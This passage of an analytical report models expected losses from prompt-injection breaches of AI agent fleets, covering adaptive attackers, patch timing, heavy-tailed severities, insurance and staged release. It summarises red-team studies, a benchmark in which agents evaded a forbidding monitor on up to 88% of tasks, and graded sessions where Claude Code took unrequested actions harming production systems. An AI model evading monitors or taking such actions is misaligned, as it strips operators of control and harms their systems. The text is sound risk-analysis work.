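No single multiplier can convert a breach rate measured on a fixed set of attacks into a rate for adaptive attackers, because the increase varies by model. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) started with a standard attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday agent tasks, and had a language model rewrite it after each failure, for up to 601 attempts per scenario. The share of scenarios with a breach rose from 10.4% to 68.2% for the open model Qwen3.6-35B, a factor of 6.6. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, it rose from 4.1%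 to 6.2% (four to six of 97 scenarios), a factor of 1.5.

PIPETTE, the system that trains agents on varied attacks, shows a similar contrast. Zorz reports that off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts against agents trained with it, while attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. Adaptation explains only part of this gap, because the 40 tasks are the same preselected weak spots as in the retraining test, and the first figure is a share of attempts while the second is a share of tasks. By the simple retry formula, 250 independent attempts with a 0.5% chance each would have a 71% chance of at least one success, so most of the 40 tasks seem to have been much harder to attack than the 0.5% suggests.

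Jailbreaks follow the same pattern. In tests of three Claude models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that fixed disguises for harmful requests now almost always fail, and that most of the remaining successes come from attacks that adapt from one attempt to the next.

Sometimes the agent itself adapts. Crosley describes a benchmark of 50 tasks that the agent could complete only by doing something a monitor forbade. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to evade the monitor, but with three tries per task, some models got around it on up to 88% of tasks. Estimating such breaches requires counting every session in which a safeguard blocks the agent's task, and there may be far more of these than hostile encounters.

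### Success as a function of effort

The most direct way to include adaptation is to measure the breach probability at several levels of attacker effort and weight each level by how common it is:

expected breaches = E × Σ w(e) × S(e)

Here E is the number of hostile encounters, w(e) is the share of them in which the attacker has put in effort e, and S(e) is the chance of a breach after that much effort. All the numbers in this table are invented and describe a fleet with 1,000 hostile encounters a year.

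| Practice before the attack | Share of encounters | Chance of a breach | Expected breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a copied attack) | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| About 100 attempts | 9% | 2% | 1.8 |
| About 1,000 attempts | 1% | 20% | 2.0 |
| All encounters | 100% | | 4.7 |

The most practised attackers account for 1% of encounters but over 40% of breaches. If their share of encounters rose to 3%, replacing copied attacks, the expected number of breaches would nearly double, to 8.7. Testers can measure S(e) by running adaptive attacks at several budgets, but they can't measure w(e). Operators may not be able to estimate w(e) from their logs either, because attackers can practise elsewhere. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting a price to $0.50.

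Repeating independent attempts is a poor substitute for testing with an attacker that adapts. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. With the same number of attempts, the attacker with feedback succeeded more often, and its advantage grew as both made more attempts.

The number of attempts is also an incomplete measure of effort. One attacking model in the comparison by Damianakis and Psounis broke into 42.6% of the Qwen scenarios on its first attempt because it had already trained on other targets. They estimate that this training would take at least 78 hours on one graphics processor. Total cost, including preparation, is therefore a better measure of effort.

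Even an adaptive test doesn't give an upper bound on how often the best attack would succeed. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google result in which a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts broke into Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios, while one restricted to a single family of techniques succeeded in 64%. The general attacker could have used that family too, but had not searched it thoroughly. Damianakis and Psounis say their own results are neither an estimate of real-world risk nor an upper bound on what other attackers could achieve.

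### The cost of the first working attack

An operator can instead estimate how much work it takes to find a successful attack. This requires several skilled teams that all record their hours, even if they find nothing. Suppose ten testers each spend 100 hours on the agent without success. If every hour has the same small chance of producing a working attack, the rule of three gives an upper bound on that chance of 3/1,000, or 0.3% per hour. At that rate, attackers who spend 231 hours in total have an even chance of finding one.

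The relevant total of attacker hours includes everyone's work on the same agent, because an attack developed against another customer may also work on the fleet. If attackers worldwide spend 10,000 hours a year, 1,000 hours of testing without a breach put no useful limit on the chance that someone discovers a working attack.

The calculation also assumes that attackers are no better than the testers and that later hours are no more productive than earlier ones. On ten data-theft tasks, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks, so we could infer little about the stronger attacker from a thousand hours without a breach by the weaker one.

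Cost matters because many attackers want to make a profit. SecurityWeek quotes a Google DeepMind white paper whose stated aim is to increase the "complexity, cost, and sophistication" of a successful attack, not to make success impossible. Suppose, using invented figures, that a working attack costs $50,000 to find and each breach earns the attacker $500. The attacker breaks even after 100 breaches. One company with few agents may not be worth the $50,000, but a thousand companies that run the same agent probably are.

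Searching for an attack that works can take very little computing time. In the tests by Damianakis and Psounis, each attempt took about 0.6 seconds on one graphics processor, so 601 attempts took about six minutes. Someone attacking a commercial agent would also pay usage fees and risk losing accounts.

### Worst-case and game-theoretic bounds

Security researchers usually judge a defence by the strongest attack against it, and a loss estimate can do the same by replacing p with the highest q(a) over all possible attacks. Testing can only raise this figure. Rehberger's runs show, with the usual statistical confidence, that the highest q(a) for Opus 5 in auto mode was at least 15%. The 720 trials don't rule out 100%, so the worst case for the fleet is 1,000 breaches a year.

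An operator with several defences can use game theory to lower the worst-case breach probability. Suppose attack X gets past safeguard A 40% of the time and safeguard B 5% of the time, and the rates are reversed for attack Y. An operator who always uses A faces a 40% breach probability, because the attacker will choose X. An operator who picks A or B at random for each session faces 22.5% against either attack. This guarantee holds only if the list of attacks is complete. If an unlisted attack Z gets past both safeguards half the time, the worst case is 50%.

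The worst case is most useful when something outside the model limits what the agent can do. If, for illustration, 90% of the fleet's hostile encounters occur in sessions where the agent has no access to money, private data or the open internet, and no breach is possible in those sessions, the worst case falls from 1,000 breaches to 100. Using the lower figure requires evidence that the restrictions hold. Damianakis and Psounis replayed successful attacks against three defences that control what the agent is allowed to do, and between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again without being adapted to the new defences. The defences also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

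### Discovery and reuse until a patch

Real attacks often spread in bursts. Somebody finds a method, others copy it, and it keeps working until a patch stops it. A simple model needs four inputs: the chance that someone discovers a method in a given year, the number of encounters per week that use it, its success rate, and the number of weeks until a patch. Multiplying the weekly encounters by the weeks until a patch gives the total number of encounters before the patch.

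For the invented fleet, suppose the yearly chance of discovery is 50%, attackers use the method in 200 encounters before a patch, and it succeeds 60% of the time. The expected number of breaches is

0.5 × 200 × 0.6 = 60 a year

The expected count of 60 breaches a year is higher than both upper bounds from the clean test, 4.2 with runs as units and 41 with scenarios as units. Almost no year comes close to that average, because half have no breaches from a new method and the others have about 120. If breaches were independent, a fleet with the same expected count would nearly always have between 45 and 75 a year. An operator who budgeted for that range would budget too much in half the years and too little in the others.

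The model allows only one discovery a year. If discoveries happen independently at a constant rate, a 50% chance of at least one means an average of 0.69 a year, and the expected number of breaches rises to 83.

The fleet normally has about 20 hostile encounters a week, so if every attacker switches to the new method, it takes about ten weeks to reach 200 encounters. The next table varies the time to patch and keeps the other inputs fixed.

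| Time from first use to patch | Encounters using the method | Breaches after a discovery | Expected breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 week | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 weeks | 80 | 48 | 24 |
| 10 weeks | 200 | 120 | 60 |
| 26 weeks | 520 | 312 | 156 |

Much of the delay may pass before anyone notices the problem. At 12 breaches a week, an operator whose monitoring detects one breach in ten will discover the problem after an average of ten breaches, which takes less than a week. If monitoring detects one in 100, discovery takes more than eight weeks on average. Better monitoring could therefore prevent more breaches than faster programming, though neither helps if an attacker sends all 200 messages in one morning.

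The first patch may stop only some attacks. Anthropic describes a two-week project in which Apollo Research attacked auto mode, shared some of its successful attacks and then retested the improved version on others it had kept secret. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that auto mode had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Suppose the fleet gets a patch after four weeks, but half of the attackers' variants still work until a second patch at ten weeks. A discovery would then lead to 84 breaches instead of 48.

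Operators can't always expect a patch for an attack method. Crosley notes that a Claude Code release on 1 September narrowed what auto mode approves, but it is unclear from the release notes whether the changes would stop Rehberger's attack. An operator in this position has to model its own countermeasures, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. Without countermeasures, a full year of encounters that use the method would cause 600 breaches.

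Developers can also find a method before attackers do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attacks on its browser agent to do this. If the developer finds and fixes half of the methods that attackers would otherwise discover, the rate of discovery falls from 0.69 to 0.35 a year, and the chance of at least one discovery in a year falls from 50% to 29%. Training can remove most of a known weakness. For one class of attack that an early GPT-Red discovered, OpenAI reports success rates of over 95% on GPT-5.1 and under 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

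### The objection that the inputs are guesses

The inputs to the discovery model are mostly guesses, and the estimate depends heavily on them, so a critic could fairly say that someone could choose them to get a particular answer. The 60% success rate has some support from Rehberger's three successes in five runs, but its interval of 15% to 95% gives 15 to 95 expected breaches. Raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 90% raises the expected number of breaches from 12 to 108, and raising the number of encounters from 20 to 1,000 raises it from 6 to 300.

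But a forecast that leaves out adaptation uses the same model with the chance of discovery set to zero. That is also a guess, and a worse one, because Rehberger has already found a working attack. His discovery shows that the chance is above zero, although one discovery is too few to estimate a rate.

An operator who doesn't want to guess the yearly chance of a discovery can calculate the break-even chance, at which new methods add as many expected breaches as the bound of 4.2. The fleet has 120 breaches after a discovery, so the break-even chance is 4.2/120, or 3.5%. Deciding whether the actual chance is higher or lower than 3.5% is much easier than choosing a number. With scenarios as units, the bound is 41 and the break-even chance is 34%, and it is harder to decide whether the actual chance is above or below that.

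A report can also legitimately give no figure for adaptive attacks and state that its forecast covers only attacks like those in the test. This assumes nothing about other attacks as long as readers remember the restriction, but someone who budgets from a single number will treat it as the total. Listing the fixed-set bound and the discovery scenarios on separate lines is safer. Adding the bound of 4.2 to the scenario figure of 60 would not give a 95% bound, because no test supports the 60.

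### What a fixed-set bound is still good for

Fixed sets of attacks are well suited to comparing versions, because a change in the breach rate reflects a change in the agent or its safeguards, apart from chance. An adaptive test is less convenient because the attacker may have become stronger between runs. But a fixed set has to stay secret, or developers may train on it, and it has to be hard enough that some versions fail. Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 all had no breaches in auto mode, so the 72 scenarios can't be used to rank them.

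A fixed set of scenarios can also show that an agent is unsafe. If an attack in the set succeeds 30% of the time, an adaptive attacker who can recreate that situation will do at least as well, because they can always fall back on the same attack. But a clean result doesn't show that the agent is safe against adaptive attackers.

The upper bound is still useful for unsophisticated attacks, which people copy from public examples and send to many targets without checking the results. These may make up most of the fleet's hostile encounters. An operator can check this by comparing attacks found in real sessions with the kinds of attack in the test. If 900 of the 1,000 yearly encounters match and the test represents them fairly, the bound on expected breaches from those 900 is 3.7 if the units are runs, or 37 if they are scenarios. For the other 100, the operator needs one of the adaptive models.

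## Turning breach counts into expected losses

Based on the clean test, the invented fleet's expected number of breaches per year is at most 4.2 if runs are the units and at most 41 if scenarios are. It is 60 if someone may discover a new attack that others reuse until it is patched. An operator converts these counts into expected losses by multiplying them by mean severity, which the first example set at an invented $2,000.

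### Why the mean and not the median

The median loss describes a typical breach, but a budget has to cover the total loss, which is the number of breaches times the mean. Suppose nine breaches cost $10,000 each and the tenth costs $650,000. The total is $740,000, or $74,000 per breach on average. An operator who multiplied the median of $10,000 by ten would budget only $100,000.

Analysts often describe losses like these with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. If σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

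mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

From here on, I use invented values for the fleet's severity: a median of $10,000 and a σ of 2. About two thirds of breaches then cost between $1,400 and $74,000. The mean is also about $74,000, and 84% of breaches cost less than that.

The most expensive 1% of breaches account for a share Φ(σ − 2.33) of the expected loss, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and 2.33 is its 99th percentile. When σ is 2, that share is 37%, and each of those breaches costs more than $1 million. The cheaper half of breaches accounts for only 2.3% of the expected loss.

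This makes the mean hard to learn from experience. An operator with records of 50 past breaches has a 61% chance of having seen none of the costliest 1%, and the average loss in those records will usually be below the true mean. Fitting a lognormal curve to a small number of losses still leaves the mean very uncertain. Suppose the logarithms of ten past losses have a standard deviation of 2. The 95% interval for σ runs from 1.4 to 3.7, so even if the median were known to be $10,000, the mean could be anywhere from $26,000 to nearly $8 million. With 100 past losses and the same standard deviation, the range narrows to between $47,000 and $149,000.

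### From one breach to a year of losses

Let N be the number of breaches in a year and X the severity of one breach. The year's total loss, L, is the sum of N severities. Insurers call this a compound model, and two formulas summarise it:

E[L] = E[N] × E[X]

Var(L) = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × E[X]²

Here E is the mean and Var the variance. The formula for the mean requires that average severity doesn't depend on how many breaches occur, but it holds even if the severities depend on one another. The variance formula also requires severities to be uncorrelated with each other and equally variable, whatever the count. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, describe the usual assumption that the count and all the severities are independent.

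The requirement on the mean matters when bad years bring worse breaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of years have two breaches averaging $10,000 each and the other half have ten averaging $100,000 each. Multiplying the average count, six, by the average of the two severities, $55,000, gives $330,000 a year, but the true average annual loss is $510,000. The operator can avoid the error by averaging severity over breaches instead of years. That average is $85,000, because most breaches happen in the bad years, and six times $85,000 is $510,000.

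The fleet averages 4.2 breaches a year, for an expected annual loss of $310,000. If the number of breaches follows a Poisson distribution, the annual loss has a standard deviation of $1.1 million, more than three times the mean. Almost all of that deviation comes from variation in the loss per breach.

Clustering also matters when 60 breaches are expected. If the count were Poisson, the standard deviation of the loss would be $4.2 million. In the discovery model, half of years have no breaches from a new method and the others have about 120, so the variance of the count is about 3,600 instead of 60. This raises the standard deviation of the loss to $6.1 million, while the mean stays at $4.4 million. Even $6.1 million may be too low, because one method used 120 times will probably reach similar data each time, which would make the severities correlated.

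### What past cyber losses look like

There is little data on what breaches by AI agents cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that public incident databases rarely if ever give exact dollar costs. It suggests extrapolating from similar incidents that didn't involve AI, such as data leaks and bad financial advice by employees.

Malavasi and colleagues analysed a commercial database of 132,126 cyber events between 2008 and 2020. Only 3,792 of the records, under 3%, included both a loss in dollars and the company details they needed. The mean loss was above the median in every category, often by a wide margin.

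| Type of event | Losses | Median | Mean | Mean ÷ median | σ of a lognormal with that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and social engineering | 179 | $0.55 million | $8.9 million | 16 | 2.4 |
| Malicious data breach | 719 | $0.53 million | $24.9 million | 47 | 2.8 |
| Network or website disruption | 159 | $0.18 million | $21.2 million | 118 | 3.1 |

The fleet's σ of 2 is small by this standard, since it makes the mean only 7.4 times the median. The dollar amounts are a poor guide to losses from agents, because companies avoid reporting cyber losses and the database relies on public sources such as news, regulators and breach notices. The ratios are more useful, though they too come from the few events with a known loss.

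These distributions have heavy tails. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) notes that the term has no single definition. A distribution qualifies if its hazard rate falls towards zero, which means that the larger a loss has already grown, the less likely it is to stop there. The lognormal distribution meets this condition and still has a finite mean, but some distributions with heavier tails don't have one. If the chance of a loss above x shrinks in proportion to x^(−τ), the mean is finite only when τ (tau) is greater than 1.

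Malavasi and colleagues estimated that τ was typically below 0.5, whether they grouped the losses by type of event or by industry, and concluded that cyber losses mostly have no finite mean. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analyzed complaints filed with the French Gendarmerie, a national police force, and reached the opposite conclusion. They say losses must have a finite mean to be insurable. Both results may be right for their own data, since one sample is police complaints and the other is publicly reported losses, most of them American. An operator can't tell from either result whether losses from an agent's breaches will have a finite mean.

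### Losses with no finite mean

Suppose the fleet's severity followed a Pareto distribution, a standard model for such tails, with τ at 0.5 and the same median of $10,000. The smallest loss is then $2,500, and a loss 100 times as large is only ten times as rare. The average of past losses keeps rising as the record grows and never levels off, because sooner or later a new loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined.

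No company can lose an infinite amount, so the loss from any breach has a maximum. With a cap of c dollars per breach, the Pareto mean is 2 × √(2,500 × c) − 2,500. The table compares this mean with the lognormal mean under the same cap.

| Most that one breach can cost | Mean severity, lognormal | Mean severity, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $27,100 | $29,100 |
| $1 million | $56,400 | $97,500 |
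| $10 million | $71,300 | $314,000 |
| $100 million | $73,800 | $998,000 |
| No cap | $73,900 | infinite |

With a cap of $100,000, choosing between the lognormal and Pareto distributions hardly changes the mean loss. With a cap of $100 million, the Pareto mean is more than 13 times the lognormal mean and depends mainly on the analyst's choice of cap. An operator who can enforce a low cap therefore doesn't need to determine which distribution better describes the tail.

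Limited permissions are the most direct way to enforce a cap on losses. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) assign average exposed assets of $2,000 to a customer whose agent mostly reads, and $250,000 to one whose agent runs financial operations. They argue that a general-purpose agent with unrestricted permissions isn't insurable, and that insurers should cover an agent only in a defined role with bounded permissions. The cap has to apply to the whole breach, because a limit of $10,000 per payment still allows a $1 million loss if a hijacked agent can make 100 payments. Losses from stolen data are harder to cap because no setting determines how much a leaked file will cost, although restricting an agent to one customer's records prevents it from leaking other customers' records.

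An insurance limit caps the insurer's payment without reducing the total harm. If a policy pays at most $1 million per breach with no deductible, the insurer's average payment under the lognormal distribution is $56,400. The operator or whoever the breach harmed bears the other $17,500 of mean severity. Under the Pareto distribution, the limit gives the insurer a finite average payment of $97,500, but the remaining loss still has no finite mean.

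Trout and colleagues also suggest that red teaming can put an upper limit on severity, by showing the most sensitive data an agent can leak or the most damaging instruction it will follow. But attackers may find something worse than the testers did, so the limit has to come from a restriction that holds whatever the agent does.

### Severity grades for flagged sessions

The closest thing to severity data for agents comes from Anthropic, which graded Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 on its 0-to-10 harm scale. A grade of 7 means harm to a live production system, such as deleting rows from its database. In 6.3% of the graded sessions with manual approval, Claude Code took an action graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

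All these sessions had something in common: Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged them for review. Applying the 2.4% to all 10 million of the fleet's yearly sessions would give 240,000 serious incidents. The correct calculation is

serious incidents = sessions × [f × h + (1 − f) × u]

where f is the share of sessions that the pipeline flags, h is the rate of serious harm among them, and u is the rate among the rest. Anthropic published h but not f or u. If the pipeline flagged one session in 10,000 (an invented share), the flagged sessions would contain 24 serious incidents a year. If it flagged one in 1,000, they would contain 240. Serious harm in just one in 100,000 of the unflagged sessions would add another 100.

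Comparing the two modes also requires the missing shares of sessions flagged in each mode. Suppose the pipeline flags one manual session in 1,000 but three auto mode sessions in 1,000. The flagged sessions would then contain 6.3 serious incidents per 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Anthropic's figures support the narrower finding that a flagged session was less likely to contain serious unrequested harm in auto mode.

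The grades also don't convert directly into dollars. A level 7 deletion may take an afternoon to fix if the company has a backup, but may cost millions if it doesn't. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, a model did the grading, and the harm need not have involved an attacker.

An operator could still use such a scale by grading its own breaches and assigning a cost to each band. In an invented example where 90% of breaches cost $5,000, 9% cost $100,000 and 1% cost $5 million, the mean cost is $63,500 per breach, and the worst band accounts for 79% of it. The operator should therefore put most of its effort into estimating the frequency and cost of that band, for which it has the fewest examples.

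### Asking experts

When records are missing, analysts ask experts for estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early risk models for AI have to rely heavily on such estimates because many of the risks have no precedent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of criminals and states using AI for cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success to get an expected annual loss.

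Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1 while damage has no such limit. The resulting distribution of total risk was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. Murray and colleagues also had a language model play the part of experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

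The wording of the analyst's question also matters. Murray and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to report the most likely value when asked for their best guess. For the fleet's lognormal distribution, the most likely loss, where the curve peaks, is only $183. If an operator asked colleagues what a breach would most likely cost and multiplied their answer by the number of breaches, the estimate could be too low by a factor of 400, even if every colleague answered correctly.

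To avoid this, Murray and colleagues also ask for the highest and lowest plausible values and fit a bounded distribution called PERT, whose mean is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

Capping the loss at a maximum keeps the mean finite, but the mean may depend mostly on that maximum. With a minimum of $1,000, a most likely value of $10,000 and a maximum of $1 million (all invented), the mean is $173,500. Raising the maximum to $10 million raises the mean to $1.67 million.

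### What insurers know

Trout and colleagues propose an insurance premium based on severity, probability and exposure, the same three factors as in the basic loss formula. They adjust it for the system's design, the industry and the risk that many customers suffer losses together. Insurers have a financial reason to get these numbers right, but their prices may not be a good source yet, because performance tests would supply the probability until insurers have enough claims.

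Insurers mostly don't set current prices with such a calculation. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that much of the market adds AI cover to ordinary technology policies and bases premiums on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. A few specialists run their own tests. The article's author, a former insurance executive, had not seen anyone publicly demonstrate how to get from a test result to loss frequency, severity and a price.

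According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, standalone AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. These ranges are too wide to use for estimating the fleet's mean severity, but the limits do show that insurers cap what they will pay.

Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argued in June 2026 that existing AI evaluations suit underwriters poorly because they focus on measured performance rather than behaviour in real conditions (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). The broker's head of cyber security warned that insurers without independent access to a model may charge extra for their own uncertainty (Insurance Business, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). A high premium can therefore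 mean that the agent is dangerous or that the insurer knows little about it.

Claims involving agents are also hard to investigate. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li describes two incidents in which it was difficult to reconstruct what an agent had done and why, partly because the records were sparse. Without that reconstruction, more claims won't produce good severity data.

Insurers can sometimes price a risk with few past claims. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers priced nuclear accidents remarkably accurately by the 1970s with very little data. But reactors change slowly, while the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, so loss records for agents may be out of date by the time they are long enough to use.

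Xu and colleagues show how an insurer might price one agent task. In their example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a live database without a trial run. They estimate a 22.1% chance of failure and a loss of $29,200 if it fails, which gives an expected loss of $6,453. Their premium is $12,324, nearly twice as much, mostly because it includes a charge equal to 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In their simulations, premiums without a charge of this kind usually failed to cover the claims. The dollar amounts come from scenarios built on public incidents, not from insurance claims. An expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues say this doesn't validate the size of the losses.

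### The fleet's yearly loss

Each expected loss in the table is the breach count multiplied by the invented mean severity of $73,900. The last column gives the chance of at least one breach above $1 million in a year. This calculation assumes that the expected count equals the figure shown and that severities are independent. For the first two rows, it also assumes that breaches occur independently.

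| Basis | Breaches a year | What the count is | Expected loss a year | Chance of a breach above $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test, independent trials | 4.2 | 95% upper bound on the expected count | $0.3 million | 4.4% |
| Clean test, scenarios as units | 41 | 95% upper bound on the expected count | $3.0 million | 35% |
| Discovery and reuse of a new attack | 60 | Expectation from invented inputs | $4.4 million | 36% |

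The losses in the first two rows would be 95% upper bounds on the expected loss if exposure and mean severity were known. Both are invented here, and an operator who estimated them would have to allow for error in each. To estimate the expected loss instead of a bound on it, the operator can use the counts from the uniform prior, 1.4 and 14 breaches, which give about $0.1 million and $1.0 million. The third row's expected loss is almost 50% higher than the second's, but a breach above $1 million is about equally likely in both because half the years in the third row have no breaches.

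An operator can see which input matters most by changing one at a time. The ranges below are invented, except the one for the test's units. The first row starts from the discovery estimate of $4.4 million, and the others start from the $0.3 million estimate.

| Input | Range | Expected loss a year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first use to patch | 1 day to 26 weeks | $0.07 million to $11.5 million | 170 |
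| Share of sessions that are hostile | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $0.03 million to $3.1 million | 100 |
| Spread of severities, σ | 1 to 3 | $0.07 million to $3.8 million | 55 |
| Units of the test | Runs or scenarios | $0.3 million to $3.0 million | 10 |
| Median severity | $3,000 to $30,000 | $0.09 million to $0.9 million | 10 |
| Most that one breach can cost | $100,000 to no cap | $0.11 million to $0.3 million | 2.7 |

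The time to patch affects the expected loss most here, partly because it has the widest range, but for equal percentage changes, σ matters most. Raising the time to patch, the hostile share or the median severity by 10% raises the expected loss by 10%. Raising σ by 10%, from 2 to 2.2, raises it by 52%, because the mean depends exponentially on the square of σ. Uncertainty about σ is also harder to reduce. Operators can check a sample of sessions to estimate the hostile share and practise their response to shorten the time to patch, but to estimate σ they need data on rare large losses, which most of them have never had.

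A cap looks unimportant in the table only because the lognormal tail is fairly mild. With the Pareto tail, removing a $100,000 cap would raise the expected loss from $0.12 million to infinity. For an operator who doesn't know which tail applies, the cap is therefore more valuable than it looks in the table.

### When expected loss is the wrong criterion

Expected loss is a suitable measure for an operator that can survive its bad years and benefit from the good ones. With 4.2 expected breaches a year, the fleet has no breach above $1 million in about 96% of years, and losses in those years average $190,000. In the other 4%, losses average $2.9 million. A company with $1 million in reserves may not survive long enough for its annual losses to average $310,000.

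Such a company can set a limit on the chance of a large loss, such as a 1% yearly chance of a breach costing more than $1 million. Under the fleet's lognormal distribution, 1.07% of breaches are that large, so the company can accept an expected 0.94 breaches a year. With the bound of 0.415% per hostile encounter, it can accept about 227 encounters a year instead of 1,000. With scenarios as units, it can accept only 23. The company could limit early exposure to stay within these limits, or restrict permissions so that no breach can cost $1 million.

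The threshold can also apply to the year's total loss, since many small breaches might together exceed it. No simple formula gives the chance that the total exceeds the threshold when losses are lognormal, but a simulation can estimate it. The analyst randomly draws the number of breaches in a year, draws a severity for each, and adds up the severities. The analyst repeats this perhaps 100,000 times and counts how often the total is above the threshold.

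Value at risk, a measure from finance, is the annual loss that the operator exceeds in only a stated share of years, such as 5%. Conditional value at risk, which Xu and colleagues use in their premium, is the average loss in those worst years, but it is infinite when severity has no finite mean. The probability of a loss above a given threshold can still be calculated in that case. With the uncapped Pareto severity and 4.2 expected breaches, the chance of at least one breach costing more than $1 million is 19%.

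Losses that hit many customers at once pose a different problem, mainly for developers and insurers. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* notes that a failure in one widely used model can spread across industries.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that run the same agent. In 98% of years each company loses $10,000 on average, but in 2% a shared flaw costs each of them $500,000. The expected annual loss is $19,800 per company, or $19.8 million in total. In a year with the shared flaw, claims total $500 million.

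Adding customers doesn't help. Xu and colleagues show that if a shared failure has probability q, the variance of the average loss per customer falls only to

q × (1 − q) × (difference between the two mean losses)²

In the example, the standard deviation can't fall below about $69,000 per company, however many companies the insurer covers. The insurer needs either enough capital for the bad year, a limit on its total payments, or a policy that excludes shared failures. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from the next round of policies because they see the risks as too broad and obscure to price.

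Expected loss also depends on whose loss it is. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for consequential damage, which leaves the customer to bear it. If the customer can pay at most $1 million per breach, its mean severity is $56,400, and others bear the remaining $17,500. A company with less money would calculate a lower expected loss from the same agent, though the agent would be no safer. An operator should therefore estimate the full harm first, then show how much falls on itself, its insurer and third parties.

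Under this division, the public bears almost all of the loss from the largest harms. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for disasters above about $50 billion, such as an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to design. They propose government backstops for part of that risk. Money is also a poor measure of deaths, and the people at risk haven't agreed to exchange their safety for a lower average loss. A better criterion for such harms is a limit on the probability of the event, like the one for catastrophic aircraft failures.

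## Releasing in stages and revising the estimate

With scenarios as units, the clean test is consistent with as many as 41 breaches a year at full exposure, or about $3 million at the fleet's invented mean severity of $73,900. An operator who can't accept that risk can still release the agent to a small part of the fleet. This limits the losses if the agent is weak, and a clean record there helps justify a larger release.

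### Three stages for the fleet

The operator sets a loss budget for each stage and works out how much exposure it permits:

allowed hostile encounters = loss budget / (upper bound on p × mean severity)

The table uses an invented budget of $73,900 a quarter, the average cost of one breach. It assumes no breaches occur at any stage and each hostile encounter counts as one new independent unit, like a new test scenario. The full fleet would have 2.5 million sessions and 250 hostile encounters a quarter.

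| Quarter | Clean units at the start | 95% upper bound on p | Hostile encounters allowed | Sessions allowed | Share of the full fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 4.08% | 24 | 240,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 96 | 3.07% | 32 | 320,000 | 13% |
| 3 | 128 | 2.31% | 43 | 430,000 | 17% |

After the third stage the operator has 171 clean units and a bound of 1.74%. Because the allowed exposure is about n/3, each clean stage lengthens the record by a third and lets the next stage be a third larger. At that pace the fleet reaches full exposure in the tenth quarter. With four times the budget, it would reach full exposure in the third quarter. If the 720 runs had been independent, the first stage could have included 240 of the 250 encounters, so the choice of units changes the schedule by two years.

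If p were 4.08%, a full release would cause about ten breaches in the first quarter. The staged release would have a 63% chance of at least one breach in its first stage and a 98% chance over all three. An operator who noticed the first breach and stopped would usually suffer one breach instead of ten.

The early sessions have to be a fair sample of later ones. An operator who starts with the most careful customers learns little about the rest. A small release may also be too small to attract skilled attackers, in which case the breach probability will rise as the fleet grows. An early stage without breaches cannot rule this out.

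### An even chance of another clean run

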